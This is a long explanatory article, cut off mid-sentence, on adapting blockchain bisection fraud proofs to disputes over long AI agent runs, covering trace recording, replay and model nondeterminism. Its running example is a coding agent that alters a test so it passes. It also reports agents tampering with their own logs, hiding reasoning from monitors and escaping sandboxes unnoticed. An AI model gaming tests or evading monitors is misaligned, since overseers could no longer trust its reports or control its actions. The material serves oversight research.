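# Bisection dispute protocols as a model for overseeing long AI agent runs

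## Fraud proofs by bisection, and why long agent runs are hard to check

A bisection dispute protocol settles a disagreement about the result of a long computation. Two parties who report different results repeatedly halve the disputed part of the computation until they have narrowed their disagreement to a single step. A referee who lacks the resources to repeat the whole computation then repeats that one step to find out who is wrong. Cryptographers published the procedure for outsourced computing in 2011. Blockchain engineers later built it into systems that hold billions of dollars, where it is called a fraud proof or fault proof.

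AI agents now do work that takes thousands of steps. The people who commission it are in much the same position as the customer of a remote server, because the work is too long to repeat and the agent's own report of what it did is weak evidence. Whether bisection could settle disputes about what an agent did depends on how closely the agent's work resembles the execution of a program.

### Long runs and weak judges

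An AI agent is a language model connected to tools such as a command line, a file editor or a web browser. A surrounding program sends the model its instruction and the history so far, and the model returns text or a request to use a tool. The program carries out the request, adds the output to the history and calls the model again. A *run* is everything the agent does on one task, from the instruction to the final result. A *step* is one move from a recorded state to the next. It is a model call or a tool call in an agent's run, and a machine instruction in an ordinary program. The *state* is everything the next step depends on, which for an agent includes the text given to the model and the files the agent has changed. The *trace* is the written record of each step and state in a run.

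Suppose a run has 4,096 steps and the trace holds 500 words for each, a modest allowance when one test log can fill pages. The trace comes to about two million words. At 250 words a minute, reading it once would take about 137 hours, or more than three working weeks. One reading would still not be enough to check the run, because whether an edit at step 2,731 is harmless can depend on a file the agent opened at step 40. If the fault is in a single step, a reviewer who spot-checks forty steps at random has about a one in a hundred chance of finding it. Checking only the final result is quick, but the result may look right because of the fault.

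*Scalable oversight* refers to methods that let a weaker judge supervise work it could not check unaided. The judge may be a person, or a smaller model that people trust more. Its helpers, usually other AI systems, break the work into parts, criticise it or point to the place that matters. These helpers may be no more trustworthy than the system under supervision, so a good method has to make honest help more effective than misleading help.

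*Debate* is a scalable oversight method that researchers at OpenAI proposed in 2018. Two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a weaker judge, and training rewards the one that convinces the judge. The researchers hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to attack. A debater who knows where the opponent's argument fails can direct the judge to that point, so the judge has only that point to assess. Bisection also has two informed parties on opposite sides, who narrow their disagreement until a referee who knows little can settle it. The referee does so by calculation, whereas the judge in a debate has to rely on judgement.

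### Refereed delegation

Canetti, Riva and Rothblum (2011), in *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers*, considered a client with a weak computer who hires several powerful servers to run the same program and wants to be sure of the answer. If all the answers match and at least one server is honest, the answer is right. If they differ, a referee, who may be the client, has to find out which server is wrong. The title of the journal version, *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), names this arrangement.

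*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a later adaptation of refereed delegation to machine learning, explains why three more obvious approaches fall short. A majority vote gives the right answer only if most of the servers are honest. A trusted referee could rerun the program, but a client with such a referee would not need the servers. A cryptographic proof of correct execution makes a second server unnecessary, but Arun and colleagues estimate that producing one takes at least ten thousand times as much computation as running the program. Refereed delegation requires at least one extra execution, because two servers do the same work, but it gives the right answer as long as one server is honest.

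The procedure treats a computation as a sequence of states, which Alvarez, Arneson and colleagues (2024) write as S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ in *BoLD*. Everybody agrees on a transition function F that produces each state from the one before, so Sᵢ = F(Sᵢ₋₁). For an ordinary program, the state is the contents of the processor's registers and memory, and one application of F is one instruction.

States can be far too large to send to a weak referee, so the parties send hashes of them instead. A hash function takes data of any length and returns a short string, typically 32 bytes. The function has to be *collision-resistant*, meaning that nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. The referee can then compare two enormous states by comparing their hashes, and a party who has published the hash of a state cannot later produce a different state that matches it. A hash that a party publishes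 for this purpose is called a *commitment*.

A Merkle tree extends the trick to long lists. A party hashes every item, then hashes the hashes in pairs, and repeats the pairing until a single hash, the root, remains. Publishing the root commits the party to every item. To prove later that an item is at a certain position, the party shows the item and one neighbouring hash from each level of the tree, and the referee recomputes the path up to the root. For a list of 4,096 items, this takes twelve neighbouring hashes, or 384 bytes. In dispute protocols, a tree over the memory of one state lets a party show the referee only the cells that an instruction touches, and a tree over the whole sequence of states commits a party to a complete history.

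Call the party that asserts a result the *proposer* and the party that disputes it the *challenger*. In its plainest form the procedure goes like this:

1. Both parties commit to the starting state, where their commitments match, and to the final state, where they do not.
2. The referee asks both for their commitment to the state halfway between.
3. If these two commitments match, the referee keeps the later half of the stretch. If they differ, the referee keeps the earlier half.
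4. The referee repeats the question on the half it kept, until the stretch is one step long.
5. One party supplies the agreed state before that step, or the parts of it that the step reads, with Merkle proofs. The referee checks this material against the agreed commitment, executes the step and compares the outcome with what each party claimed.

The last item is the *one-step check*. The number of questions before it is the base-two logarithm of the number of steps, rounded up, so a computation of a million steps takes twenty questions and one of a billion takes thirty. Canetti and colleagues showed that the method works for any efficiently computable function, describing it for Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer. They also built a prototype called Quin for Windows programs on x86 processors. They tested it on commercial cloud servers and found it practical for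 both sides.

Engineers have varied the bisection protocol. In the original Arbitrum protocol, as Alvarez and colleagues describe it, the proposer alone posts the midpoint, and the challenger picks which half to dispute next. The deployed version saves rounds by cutting the disputed stretch into more than two pieces at a time. With sixteen pieces, a dispute over 4,096 steps takes three rounds.

### Why one honest party is enough

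The protocol guarantees that the right result wins if at least one party is honest, meaning that party runs the program correctly and answers every question truthfully.

At the outset, the parties agree on the state at the start of the stretch and disagree on the state at its end. If they agree on the state at the midpoint, the midpoint becomes the new start, and if they disagree, it becomes the new end. Either way, they still agree at the start and disagree at the end, and the stretch is half as long. After enough questions, it is one step long, with agreement before the step and disagreement after it. Such a step must exist, because parties who agreed at the start and after every step would also agree at the end.

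If the challenger is honest, its account of the state before the isolated step is true, and the proposer has agreed to that account. F permits only one successor to that state. The challenger has named it and the proposer has named something else, which the referee finds out by executing the step. The same argument applies if the proposer is the honest party.

The honest party needs no skill in argument to win. The dishonest party can choose where to leave the true sequence. If it returns and leaves again, bisection finds one of the departures, not necessarily the first, and any one of them is enough for the dishonest party to lose.

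If both parties are dishonest, the guarantee of a correct result no longer holds. The referee can still show that at least one of them lied but, as Arun and colleagues note, may accept a wrong result from the other. Alvarez and colleagues describe a case in which a corrupt party backs the correct result and then loses on purpose. Because of this risk, the original Arbitrum protocol required every honest party to defend the correct result separately. In its replacement, BoLD, each party commits at the start to the whole history of states, in a Merkle tree. Only one answer to each later question can then fit the commitment, and any honest participant can take over the defence of a correct claim from whoever made it. A party might also stop answering, so the original protocol gave each side a clock, as in chess, and a party whose clock reached zero lost.

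### A program of 4,096 steps

Suppose a program runs for 4,096 steps, and the proposer and the challenger agree on every state from 0 to 2,730 but differ on every state from 2,731 to the last. The referee doesn't have this information and starts in the middle.

| Question | State asked about | Do the commitments match? | Stretch still in dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,048 | yes | 2,048 to 4,096 |
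| 2 | 3,072 | no | 2,048 to 3,072 |
| 3 | 2,560 | yes | 2,560 to 3,072 |
| 4 | 2,816 | no | 2,560 to 2,816 |
| 5 | 2,688 | yes | 2,688 to 2,816 |
| 6 | 2,752 | no | 2,688 to 2,752 |
| 7 | 2,720 | yes | 2,720 to 2,752 |
| 8 | 2,736 | no | 2,720 to 2,736 |
| 9 | 2,728 | yes | 2,728 to 2,736 |
| 10 | 2,732 | no | 2,728 to 2,732 |
| 11 | 2,730 | yes | 2,730 to 2,732 |
| 12 | 2,731 | no | 2,730 to 2,731 |

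Twelve questions narrow the dispute to step 2,731, which leads from state 2,730 to state 2,731. The referee receives two hashes per question and then executes that one instruction.

Now take an agent run of the same length. A company asks a coding agent to repair its billing software, which makes discounted invoices a cent too high. One test computes such an invoice and compares it with the correct amount. The company tells the agent to make all the tests pass without weakening any. At step 2,731, after several failed repairs, the agent opens the test file and replaces the correct amount with the wrong one that the software produces. The test passes from then on. The agent spends the remaining 1,365 steps on tidying and documentation, then truthfully reports that all tests pass.

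If the proposer had filed a false trace, in which the test file never changed, this dispute would work just like the one about the program. The parties' records of the files would match up to state 2,730 and differ afterwards, so the questions in the table would lead to the edit. More probably, though, the trace is accurate and shows the edit. The parties then disagree about whether the agent behaved acceptably, so they give the same hash at every midpoint and comparing states doesn't locate the disputed step. The referee would have to ask something else at each midpoint, such as whether the agent had done anything wrong by then. The proposer would always answer no, while the challenger would answer no up to state 2,730 and yes from state 2,731. The same twelve midpoints would lead to the same step, but the referee would have to judge the edit instead of executing an instruction.

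### Fraud proofs on blockchains

The largest working use of bisection is in *optimistic rollups*. A rollup is a network that executes transactions outside a main blockchain, usually Ethereum, and reports the results back to it. An optimistic rollup reports them without proof. Participants called validators post a deposit and a claim about the network's new state, and the claim stands unless someone disputes it in time. Ethereum is the natural referee because everyone involved already relies on it, but computation on Ethereum is expensive, which limits how much it can check.

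Arbitrum is such a rollup, and BoLD is its dispute protocol. Alvarez and colleagues trace its descent from refereed delegation, writing that the two-party challenge in the original Arbitrum protocol is not much different from the method of Canetti and colleagues. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* (2025) reports that BoLD has been in use on Ethereum's main network since February 12, 2025, with around $10 billion in assets at stake.

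According to the developer documentation for Arbitrum's *BoLD*, a claim that nobody challenges becomes final after 6.4 days. One claim can cover up to 2²⁶ blocks of transactions, about 67 million, and executing a single block can take up to 2⁴² machine steps. No validator could reasonably hash every state in such a history. Arbitrum estimates that storing the hashes for one block's steps would take 4.35 terabytes, but at 32 bytes per hash it would be nearer 140 terabytes. The protocol therefore bisects on three levels. Validators first halve the range of blocks repeatedly until they disagree about a single block. They then commit to the states within that block at intervals of 2²³ machine steps, which gives up to 2¹⁹ *big steps*, and halve that range until one big step remains. Finally, they commit to the *small steps* inside it, each a single instruction of WebAssembly, a standard low-level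 program format, and bisect those.

The longest possible dispute takes 68 halvings, the sum of the exponents 26, 19 and 23. *Economic Censorship Games in Fraud Proofs* estimates that an honest party has to post at most about 60 transactions. Once the dispute is narrowed to one instruction, a contract on Ethereum executes that instruction in a small WebAssembly emulator. Arbitrum compiles its ordinary software to the same format, so validators and the contract run the same program. Validators also have to put up further deposits at the lower levels, as part of the incentives against frivolous and delaying challenges.

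Base, a rollup that the exchange Coinbase started, has specified a similar game. Base divides a fault proof into a program that recomputes the state of the chain, a virtual machine that can execute any single instruction of that program, and the game that finds the instruction. The players begin from an earlier state that everyone presumes valid. They first bisect over *output roots*, hashes that each summarise the whole chain at one block. Once they have narrowed the disagreement to the step between two consecutive blocks, they bisect over the instructions that the virtual machine executes in that step. A player who rejects a claim "attacks" it with a claim about an earlier point, and a player who accepts it but thinks the fault lies later "defends" it with a claim about a later point. These moves correspond to "no" and "yes" in the table above. At the greatest depth, the only move left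 is to have the contract execute the instruction.

It is hard to establish how often anyone has fought such a dispute over real money. Neither Arbitrum's technical description of BoLD nor Base's specification of its game gives a count, and the bisection replayed in Arbitrum's *How BoLD bisection works* took place on Sepolia, a test network. Disputes should be rare, since a validator who posts a false claim stands to lose a large deposit, and Alvarez and colleagues treat a correct claim that nobody challenges as the typical case. But disputes would also be rare if nobody had yet made a serious attempt at fraud. The case for bisection therefore rests more on the proof that it works and the money people have entrusted to it than on a history of correctly settled disputes.

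Base has moved away from the bisection game. Its Azul upgrade, which Base lists as live since May 2026, changed how the network backs its claims to Ethereum. Base describes the earlier system as "optimistic and interactive". Its specification for the new contracts requires a proof with every claim. This is usually a signature from a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that attests to what it computed. Anyone may add a zero-knowledge proof, a short cryptographic certificate of correct execution that takes little computation to check.

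A claim must also include the output roots at fixed intervals. To challenge a claim that rests on the hardware signature alone, a challenger picks an interval and submits a zero-knowledge proof that it ends in a different root. The challenger finds the faulty interval alone, without bisection, and one message covers the whole interval. In announcing the upgrade, Base (2026) gave speed as one reason, since withdrawals can become final in as little as a day when both kinds of proof agree. Another reason was that an attacker who wanted a fast withdrawal would have to break two independent systems.

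On blockchains, then, direct proof is an alternative to bisection, and Base has switched from bisection to direct proof. The same switch is less promising for agent runs as long as proving what a large model computed takes thousands of times as much computation as running the model. Even a perfect proof that the billing agent's model produced the edit at step 2,731 would not show whether the edit was acceptable.

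### Four assumptions behind the guarantee

The argument for bisection depends on one honest party and four other conditions. A blockchain meets those four by design, but an agent's run may meet them only in part.

Bisection requires both parties to agree on the program whose result they are disputing. On Arbitrum, the transition function and the list of transactions are fixed before any dispute begins, so there is only one correct result. For an agent run, the model, its settings and the surrounding software can serve as the program if the dispute is about what the model would have produced. But nobody has a program that can determine whether the agent should have changed a test file.

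The recorded state must include everything a step depends on. Otherwise, two honest parties can start from matching hashes and reach different results. Base prevented this by letting the program read outside data only through a store that serves each item by its hash, so nobody can substitute a different item. Agents read web pages that change overnight and query databases that other people are updating, so rerunning a step later may not use the same data.

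Every step also has to give the same result whenever anyone repeats it. Arbitrum states that the soundness of its protocol depends on deterministic computation. Language models usually choose their words partly at random. Even without that randomness, different processors may add the same numbers in a different order and get slightly different sums, as Arun and colleagues explain.

The last assumption is that checking one step takes little computation and gives a certain result. This is true when Ethereum checks a WebAssembly instruction, but a single model call can take trillions of arithmetic operations. At step 2,731, the referee would also have to know whether the old amount in the test was right, which may depend on a pricing rule the agent read two thousand steps earlier.

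## Choosing the claim to dispute and recording the run

Suppose the company bought the billing agent's work from a supplier and now objects to step 2,731. It could say the log is false, because the supplier ran a cheaper model than promised or altered the log afterwards. It would then be disputing an *execution claim*, which is a claim that a stated model, given stated inputs, produced the recorded output. Or it could accept the log and argue that the agent should have left the test alone. It would then be disputing a *conduct claim*, which is a claim that what the agent did was correct or acceptable. The two disputes need different evidence, and much of it is lost unless someone records it during the run, so the parties have to decide before the run starts which dispute they want to be able to settle.

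### What a won dispute proves

*EigenAI* (Ribeiro Alves, Stephens and colleagues, 2026) describes a service for disputing execution claims. The customer signs a request that fixes the model, the software container, the type of processor, the driver version, the rule for choosing each word and the random seed. The request can also include a Merkle root over any documents or tool outputs the prompt refers to. The operator runs the model and publishes the encrypted request and output with a signed receipt. Anyone may demand a rerun within a set period, and a committee of verifiers carries it out on sealed hardware. The service makes model calls repeat exactly, so the committee only has to compare bytes. An operator whose output doesn't match loses a deposit.

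A client can also test for a swapped model without a full rerun. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method in which the server commits to every activation, meaning every intermediate number the network computed. The client picks a random path from the output back to the input and recomputes each number on it, using the weights of the promised model. In experiments with image classifiers and the language model Llama-2-7B, the test never missed a substitute that behaved very differently from the promised model, but it may not catch a close imitation. The test could, for example, expose a provider who serves customers with a biased model and swaps in an unbiased one for the audit.

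If the company wins an execution dispute, it has shown that the supplier swapped the model or forged the log, but the cheaper model may still have repaired the software perfectly well. If the supplier wins, the log is genuine and the promised model produced the edit at step 2,731. This doesn't show that the edit was good, because a badly behaved model passes every execution check if it is run faithfully.

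An experiment in *Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) shows how wide this gap can be. The system it tested issues a receipt for each claim in an agent's answer, linking the claim to the passage the agent cited and to the steps that led to it. One check tests whether the receipt is intact, and another tests whether the passage supports the claim. When the researchers damaged sixteen valid receipts in nine different ways, the system rejected all 144 damaged versions. But it accepted all sixteen misleading claims worded to resemble the cited passage, because its support check looked only for shared wording. A stricter check that looks for conflicts between claim and passage did much better, though it still accepted about 7 percent of the unsupported claims in a separate set of 384 pairs.

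In a conduct dispute, the referee judges whether the logged actions broke a stated rule, assuming the log is genuine. A supplier who had deleted the test edit from the log would win easily, so a company that distrusts the log has to settle whether it is genuine before the dispute.

### Two honest runs can differ from the first step

On a blockchain, rerunning the program exposes a false claim, but rerunning an agent proves much less. Suppose the company gives the same model the same instruction twice. One run begins by listing the project's files and the other by running the tests. The first agent repairs the invoices by rounding after the discount instead of before it, while the second rewrites the function that calculates the discount. Both make every test pass without changing the tests. The recorded states differ after the first step and may never match again. Bisection between the two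 traces could then end at step 1, where the agents merely chose different first actions.

Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, measured how much repeated runs vary. They had three agent frameworks attempt 200 web tasks each and kept the 536 runs that failed. They reran each failed task three times from the beginning, using the same model with its *temperature* set to zero, which is meant to remove deliberate randomness from the choice of words. The original failure recurred in 68 percent of the reruns, but only 41 percent of the failures recurred in all three.

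Some of this variation comes from changing websites and some from the model. To isolate the model's share, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) uses ten simulated tools that always return the same output for the same input. Consistency also doesn't show that an agent is right. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) cites *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026), which found no detectable correlation over thousands of runs between an agent's accuracy and the consistency of its decisions.

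A difference between two traces therefore does not prove fault. For a sensible dispute, the parties need one recorded run and a specific accusation against it. "The agent cheated" is too vague, because each side could mean something different by it at each midpoint. "By this state, the agent had replaced a correct amount in a test with an incorrect one" is specific enough, because the change it describes is absent at the start of the run and present at the end.

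Two separate runs are still worth comparing where both make a claim about the same fact. For example, each agent has to calculate the discounted invoice total. If one gets 89.99 and the other gets 90.00, at least one total is wrong, however it was calculated. The parties would match the runs by their claims, since the step numbers in one run don't correspond to those in the other.

An execution dispute must also be about one particular run. The same instruction can lead to many different runs, but the recorded inputs, settings and random seed can identify one of them if model calls can be made to repeat exactly.

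### What the record has to contain

Most recording tools save every input that might differ on the next run and re-execute the ordinary code around it, a rule that *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) takes from older debugging software. The model's output counts as one of those inputs. *PACE* (2026), a system for controlling what agents may do with their tools, likewise uses stored model outputs in its replays, and it reports any run with fresh model calls separately, as a non-deterministic replication. Stored outputs are enough for a conduct dispute, which is about what the agent did. In an execution dispute, the referee has to produce the output again, so the record must include everything that went into the model call.

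For each model call, the record needs the exact model version, since a provider may change the weights behind a name without notice. It also needs the full context: the standing instructions, the messages so far, the descriptions of the available tools and any required output format. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) describes a system that hashes all of these together and stores the model's reply under the hash, so a change to any of them counts as a different request. The record also needs the random seed and the sampling settings, which control how randomly the model chooses its words. *Replayable Financial Agents* recommends keeping both the settings the user requested and those the software actually sent. It warns that a remote service may return different output even with the same seed.

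The record needs every tool call, with its arguments, its reply and its place in the sequence. The billing agent runs the same test command dozens of times and gets different results as the code changes, so the command alone doesn't identify the reply. Snapshots of the file system supply the missing part of the state. A recorder can store each version of a file once, under its hash, instead of making full copies, and keep a short list of which versions were in place after each step.

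The record of a long run also needs two items that are easy to forget. The first is any summary that replaces part of the history. When the history grows too long for the model to read at once, the surrounding program replaces the older part with a summary, and the model works from that afterward. The record has to keep both the summary and the text it replaced. If the summary dropped the words "without weakening any", a referee who read only the original instruction would misjudge what instruction the agent was working from at step 2,731. The second item is the messages between subagents, which are other model instances that each work on part of the task. Luan and colleagues store the order of events separately from the graph of dependencies between them, because the same graph may allow several orders.

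### Replies that nobody can fetch again

A referee can restore a file from a snapshot and rerun a test, but it can't recover last week's version of a web page from a live server or have a colleague answer an email afresh. *Proof of Execution* (2026) uses this difference to sort a run's dependencies into three groups: deterministic ones the referee can recompute, ones it can replay from a stored copy, and ones that were never captured, which a replay can't verify. Even a perfect replay shows only that the run is consistent with its own record, not what the outside world is like now.

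Debate theory already has a place for such replies. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) models a task as a program that can query an *oracle* and get each answer in one step, without an explanation of how it was produced. The oracle mainly stands for human judgement, but it can also stand for search results, sensor readings and the outputs of outside services. In the paper's model, the judge can consult the oracle directly. This is realistic for human judgement, since a referee can ask someone today whether the test edit was acceptable. But a web page the agent read last Tuesday may have changed since, so the recorded reply has to take the oracle's place, and the parties need some assurance that it is genuine.

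The assurance depends on who wrote the record. An agent that can write to its own log can falsify it. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, OpenAI has disclosed that its agents tried to tamper with the records of their own runs. The simplest protection is to have the program around the model write the record. In *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026), that program executes each tool call and signs a receipt with a key the model can't access, so the model can't forge a receipt for a call that didn't happen. But the supplier still controls the program and the key, and whoever holds the key can sign a false record that no later check will detect. Seyedkazemi Ardebili concedes the same weakness in NovaFabric, which seals a whole run with a signature, a trusted timestamp and an entry in an append-only log.

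In *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026), the service that the agent contacts, rather than the caller, signs a receipt with its own key. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, then publishes it in a public log. The receipt contains the time, the type of action, whether it succeeded, and hashes of the input and output. In a dispute, the supplier would produce the web page itself, and the referee would check it against the signed hash. Signing and encrypting take about 0.45 milliseconds of processor time per call, and a receipt occupies 467 bytes, so neither processing time nor storage is the obstacle.

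The obstacles are adoption and completeness. Figuera reports that no outside service issues such receipts yet and that none has much reason to. An action that involves no participating service, such as the billing agent's edit to a local file, leaves no receipt. A dishonest log operator could also return only ten of twenty receipts, and all ten would pass inspection.

### Recording and replay in practice

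Ordinary monitoring software is inadequate for disputes. Seyedkazemi Ardebili reviewed the documentation of eleven agent-tracing tools in June 2026 and found that none could detect later changes to a stored trace or reconstruct a recorded run.

The newer research tools can rebuild a run with few or no new model calls, within limits. In *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026), developers mark each point where an agent calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. Chronicle saves the input and output at each point and can replay the run from the saved outputs without calling the model. It can also execute selected steps again and replay the rest from the record. A referee could use this to rebuild state 2,730 from stored replies and then execute only step 2,731.

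Recording one such point took a median of 23 microseconds and added at most 1.44 kilobytes. At that rate, recording a run of 4,096 steps would take about a tenth of a second and six megabytes. But the test agents took only three steps each and used a simulated model. A coding agent might send the model 600 kilobytes of context at every call, and storing each context in full would take more than two gigabytes for a run of that length. Most of each context repeats the one before, so a recorder that saved only the additions would need far less.

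Chronicle's replay is faithful only if developers have marked every point where the run can vary. If they forget to mark a function that reads the clock or queries a database, the replay will use the current time or data without warning. *The Log is the Agent* offers a strict replay mode as a test for this problem. The mode fails if a step has read the clock, and it identifies the step.

SymTrace, a replay system built by Luan and colleagues, restarts the original agent software from its recorded initial state. Until a chosen point, it compares each request the agent makes to the model or a tool with the one recorded at that position. If they match, SymTrace returns the recorded result, and if they don't, it stops. From the chosen point onwards, the agent runs live. Replaying the early part of a run raised the rate at which the original failure recurred from 68 to 81 percent. The remaining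 variation is unsurprising because the agent generates the later part of the run afresh each time.

NovaFabric shows how much harder tools are to replay than models. In ten test scenarios it supplied every model response from the record, but it didn't yet do the same for tool replies, and only two of ten workloads that used tools ran to the end. It had recorded every required model and tool call, but its records were only about 65 percent complete across all the types of evidence the scenarios called for, because it could not yet capture some kinds of event.

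### Reasoning that never reaches the log

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a recorder can save that text. But models increasingly solve hard problems without doing so. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a technical report published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) in December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that many of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI had models answer mathematics problems without written working. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for the models AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes.

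Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model is doing. AISI found that recent models are better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they still struggle to do so over tens of thousands of words. OpenAI found that its agents write much less reasoning when they know they are being monitored, so agents that expect a dispute might also leave less reasoning to examine. The trend will probably continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) links better reasoning without written steps to better text prediction in pretraining, which developers are always trying to improve.

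A referee can settle an execution dispute without the missing reasoning. If it has the weights and the full context, it can recompute the activations, including any hidden work in them, and compare the output without understanding any of it. The missing reasoning matters more in conduct disputes. The record can show that the pricing rule was in the billing agent's context when the agent changed the test, but not whether the agent took the rule into account or meant to deceive anyone. The referee can still decide an accusation about what the agent did, but may not be able to decide one about why it did so.

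Restricting accusations to actions also has a drawback, because harmful actions can be hard to recognise without the reasoning behind them. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which one AI system reviews another's actions and reasoning. In one of AISI's experiments, the monitor saw only the actions of models trying to break out of a simulated sandbox, a closed environment that limits what they can reach. 凤凰网 reports that in the weakest sandbox, 45 percent of the attempts Claude Mythos 5.2 carried out succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with less than 15 percent for earlier models. That figure excludes the 64 percent of trials in which the model refused to try, and AISI was testing a pre-release version without its safeguards. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. A challenger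 with a complete log and more time might do better than this monitor, but would still have to notice the fault before disputing it.

### The minimum record for the billing run

The company needs only the items below, not all two million words of the trace, to dispute the edit at step 2,731. Each item makes it possible to settle a particular dispute.

| Item in the record | Dispute that nobody could settle without it | Type of claim |
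|---|---|---|
| The company's instruction | Whether the company had forbidden the agent to weaken tests | Conduct |
| The test file before and after the step | Whether the expected amount changed, and from what to what | Conduct |
| The pricing rule the agent read, with evidence of its source | Whether the old amount was correct | Conduct |
| The tool call and its reply | Whether the agent made the edit, or another program or a person did | Conduct |
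| The full context of the model call, including any summary | Whether the agent still had the instruction and the pricing rule in view, and whether the model would produce this output from this input | Both |
| Messages between subagents, if there were any | Which agent decided on the edit, and what the others had told it | Conduct |
| The agent's final report | Whether the agent disclosed the edit | Conduct |
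| The model version, software environment, sampling settings and seed | Whether the promised model produced the edit | Execution |
| A commitment to the whole record, published when the run ended | Whether somebody altered the log afterwards | Both |

A company that trusts its supplier to run the right model could leave the seed and sampling settings out of the record and still prove that the agent weakened a test. It would need to record the pricing rule, though, because otherwise the files would show only that one number had replaced another, and the supplier could say that the agent had corrected a mistake in the test. The test results are less important, because the referee can rerun the tests on the saved files, provided the software environment is on record and the tests don't depend on the date or an outside service.

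Nobody knows in advance that the problem will occur at step 2,731, so the recorder has to save these items for every step. The supplier will usually store them, and may benefit from withholding the page with the pricing rule. A commitment would prove that the supplier had changed the page, but can't recover a page that the supplier withholds. EigenAI addresses this by publishing the encrypted log to separate storage as soon as the model has run. A contract could also count a missing item against the party responsible for keeping it, much as Arbitrum's original protocol made a party lose if it stopped responding.

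## Making model calls repeatable, or tolerating their differences

If the company suspects that a cheaper model made the edit at step 2,731, it can give the promised model the recorded context again and compare the outputs. A mismatch alone doesn't prove that the supplier cheated, because repeating a model call can give a different result even when the supplier is honest. One remedy is to make calls *bitwise reproducible*, meaning that they give exactly the same bits whenever anyone repeats them. The other is to work out how much outputs can differ without cheating and object only to larger differences.

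### Why the same prompt gives different outputs

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each position, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the result.

Some of the variation is deliberate, because the software usually picks each token at random, with better odds for tokens that have higher logits. A common way to do this is to add a random number, multiplied by the temperature, to each logit and take the token with the highest total. The random numbers come from a generator that produces the same sequence from the same seed, so anyone who knows the seed can reproduce them. At temperature zero, the random numbers have no effect, and the software takes the token with the highest logit.

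The remaining variation comes from rounding. Processors keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. For example, a machine that keeps four significant digits can get two different results when it adds 1,000, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 1,000 + 0.4, it rounds 1,000.4 to 1,000, and adding the second 0.4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Real processors keep about seven significant digits in the common 32-bit format and fewer in the shorter formats language models usually use, but a model performs billions of additions for every token.

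The order changes because servers handle many customers' requests together, in batches. Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM-42* that *kernels*, the low-level programs that multiply matrices on a graphics processor (GPU), divide a long sum among parallel units according to the size of the batch. They may add it up in one piece for one batch size and in several pieces for another, combining the subtotals at the end. The rounding in the billing agent's model call therefore depends on how many other people are using the server. Some models send each token through only a few of their many parts, and in these models other customers' tokens can also affect which parts are used, as Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) point out in *DiFR*.

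Hardware also affects whether results repeat. Ribeiro Alves and colleagues ran the same software on two generations of Nvidia processors, the A100 and the H100. The logits differed by about one part in ten million, and none of the results matched bit for bit. During testing they also found variation caused by faulty memory, which they fixed by turning on error correction.

Differences this small usually leave the text unchanged, because the top token's logit is well above the others. They matter when two tokens are nearly tied. Suppose the billing agent has written "I will" and the logits for the next token are 21.40312 for "fix" and 21.40311 for "check". On a busier server, a different order of addition lowers the logit for "fix" to 21.40310, and the agent writes "check" instead. The two runs then continue from different text, and one may open the invoice code while the other opens the test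 file.

Gond and colleagues measured this effect with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They ran 350 requests one at a time, then repeated them on a server that was handling other requests, and compared the first 512 tokens of each output. Typically, hundreds of tokens matched before the first difference, and some outputs matched to the end. After a first difference, the next one usually followed almost immediately. Outputs can differ even at temperature zero, which removes the deliberate randomness. Karvonen and colleagues cite an experiment in which 1,000 runs of one prompt at that setting gave 80 different outputs on a 235-billion-parameter model. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) also attributes such differences to numerical precision, and warns that fixing the seed is not always enough.

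### Repeating the calculation exactly

Arun and colleagues describe Verde, their version of refereed delegation, mainly for training, in which a network's weights change a little at each of many *training steps*. Verde narrows the dispute to one training step and then to a single operation within it. Arun and colleagues say Verde extends directly to running a finished model.

To find the disputed training step, each server saves checkpoints of the weights at agreed intervals and sends the referee a hash of each. Verde has the servers send the whole list of hashes at once instead of using the usual repeated halving. It uses fewer than 100 checkpoints at a time, and 100 hashes take up about three kilobytes, so sending them all is quicker than up to seven rounds of questions. The referee finds the first mismatch between the two lists. The servers then rerun only the training between the last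 matching checkpoint and the first differing one, saving checkpoints at shorter intervals, and the process repeats until the disputed stretch is a single training step.

With 20 checkpoints at each level, the servers repeat a twentieth of the training, then a twentieth of that, and so on. The repeated work adds up to 1/19 of the training, or about 5.3 percent, which is within the 6 percent limit that Arun and colleagues give. For a model with eight billion parameters, storing the weights at these checkpoints takes a few hundred gigabytes. Using 100 checkpoints cuts the repeated work to about 1 percent but raises the storage to a few terabytes.

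The referee could now execute the disputed training step, but this would require a machine about as powerful as the servers' own and a checkpoint of many gigabytes. Verde therefore goes on to look for the first disputed *operator*, which is one operation on whole arrays of numbers, such as a matrix multiplication. Each server lists the operators in the training step in an agreed order, with hashes of everything that goes into and comes out of each one. The referee finds the first entry that differs and asks what the difference is:

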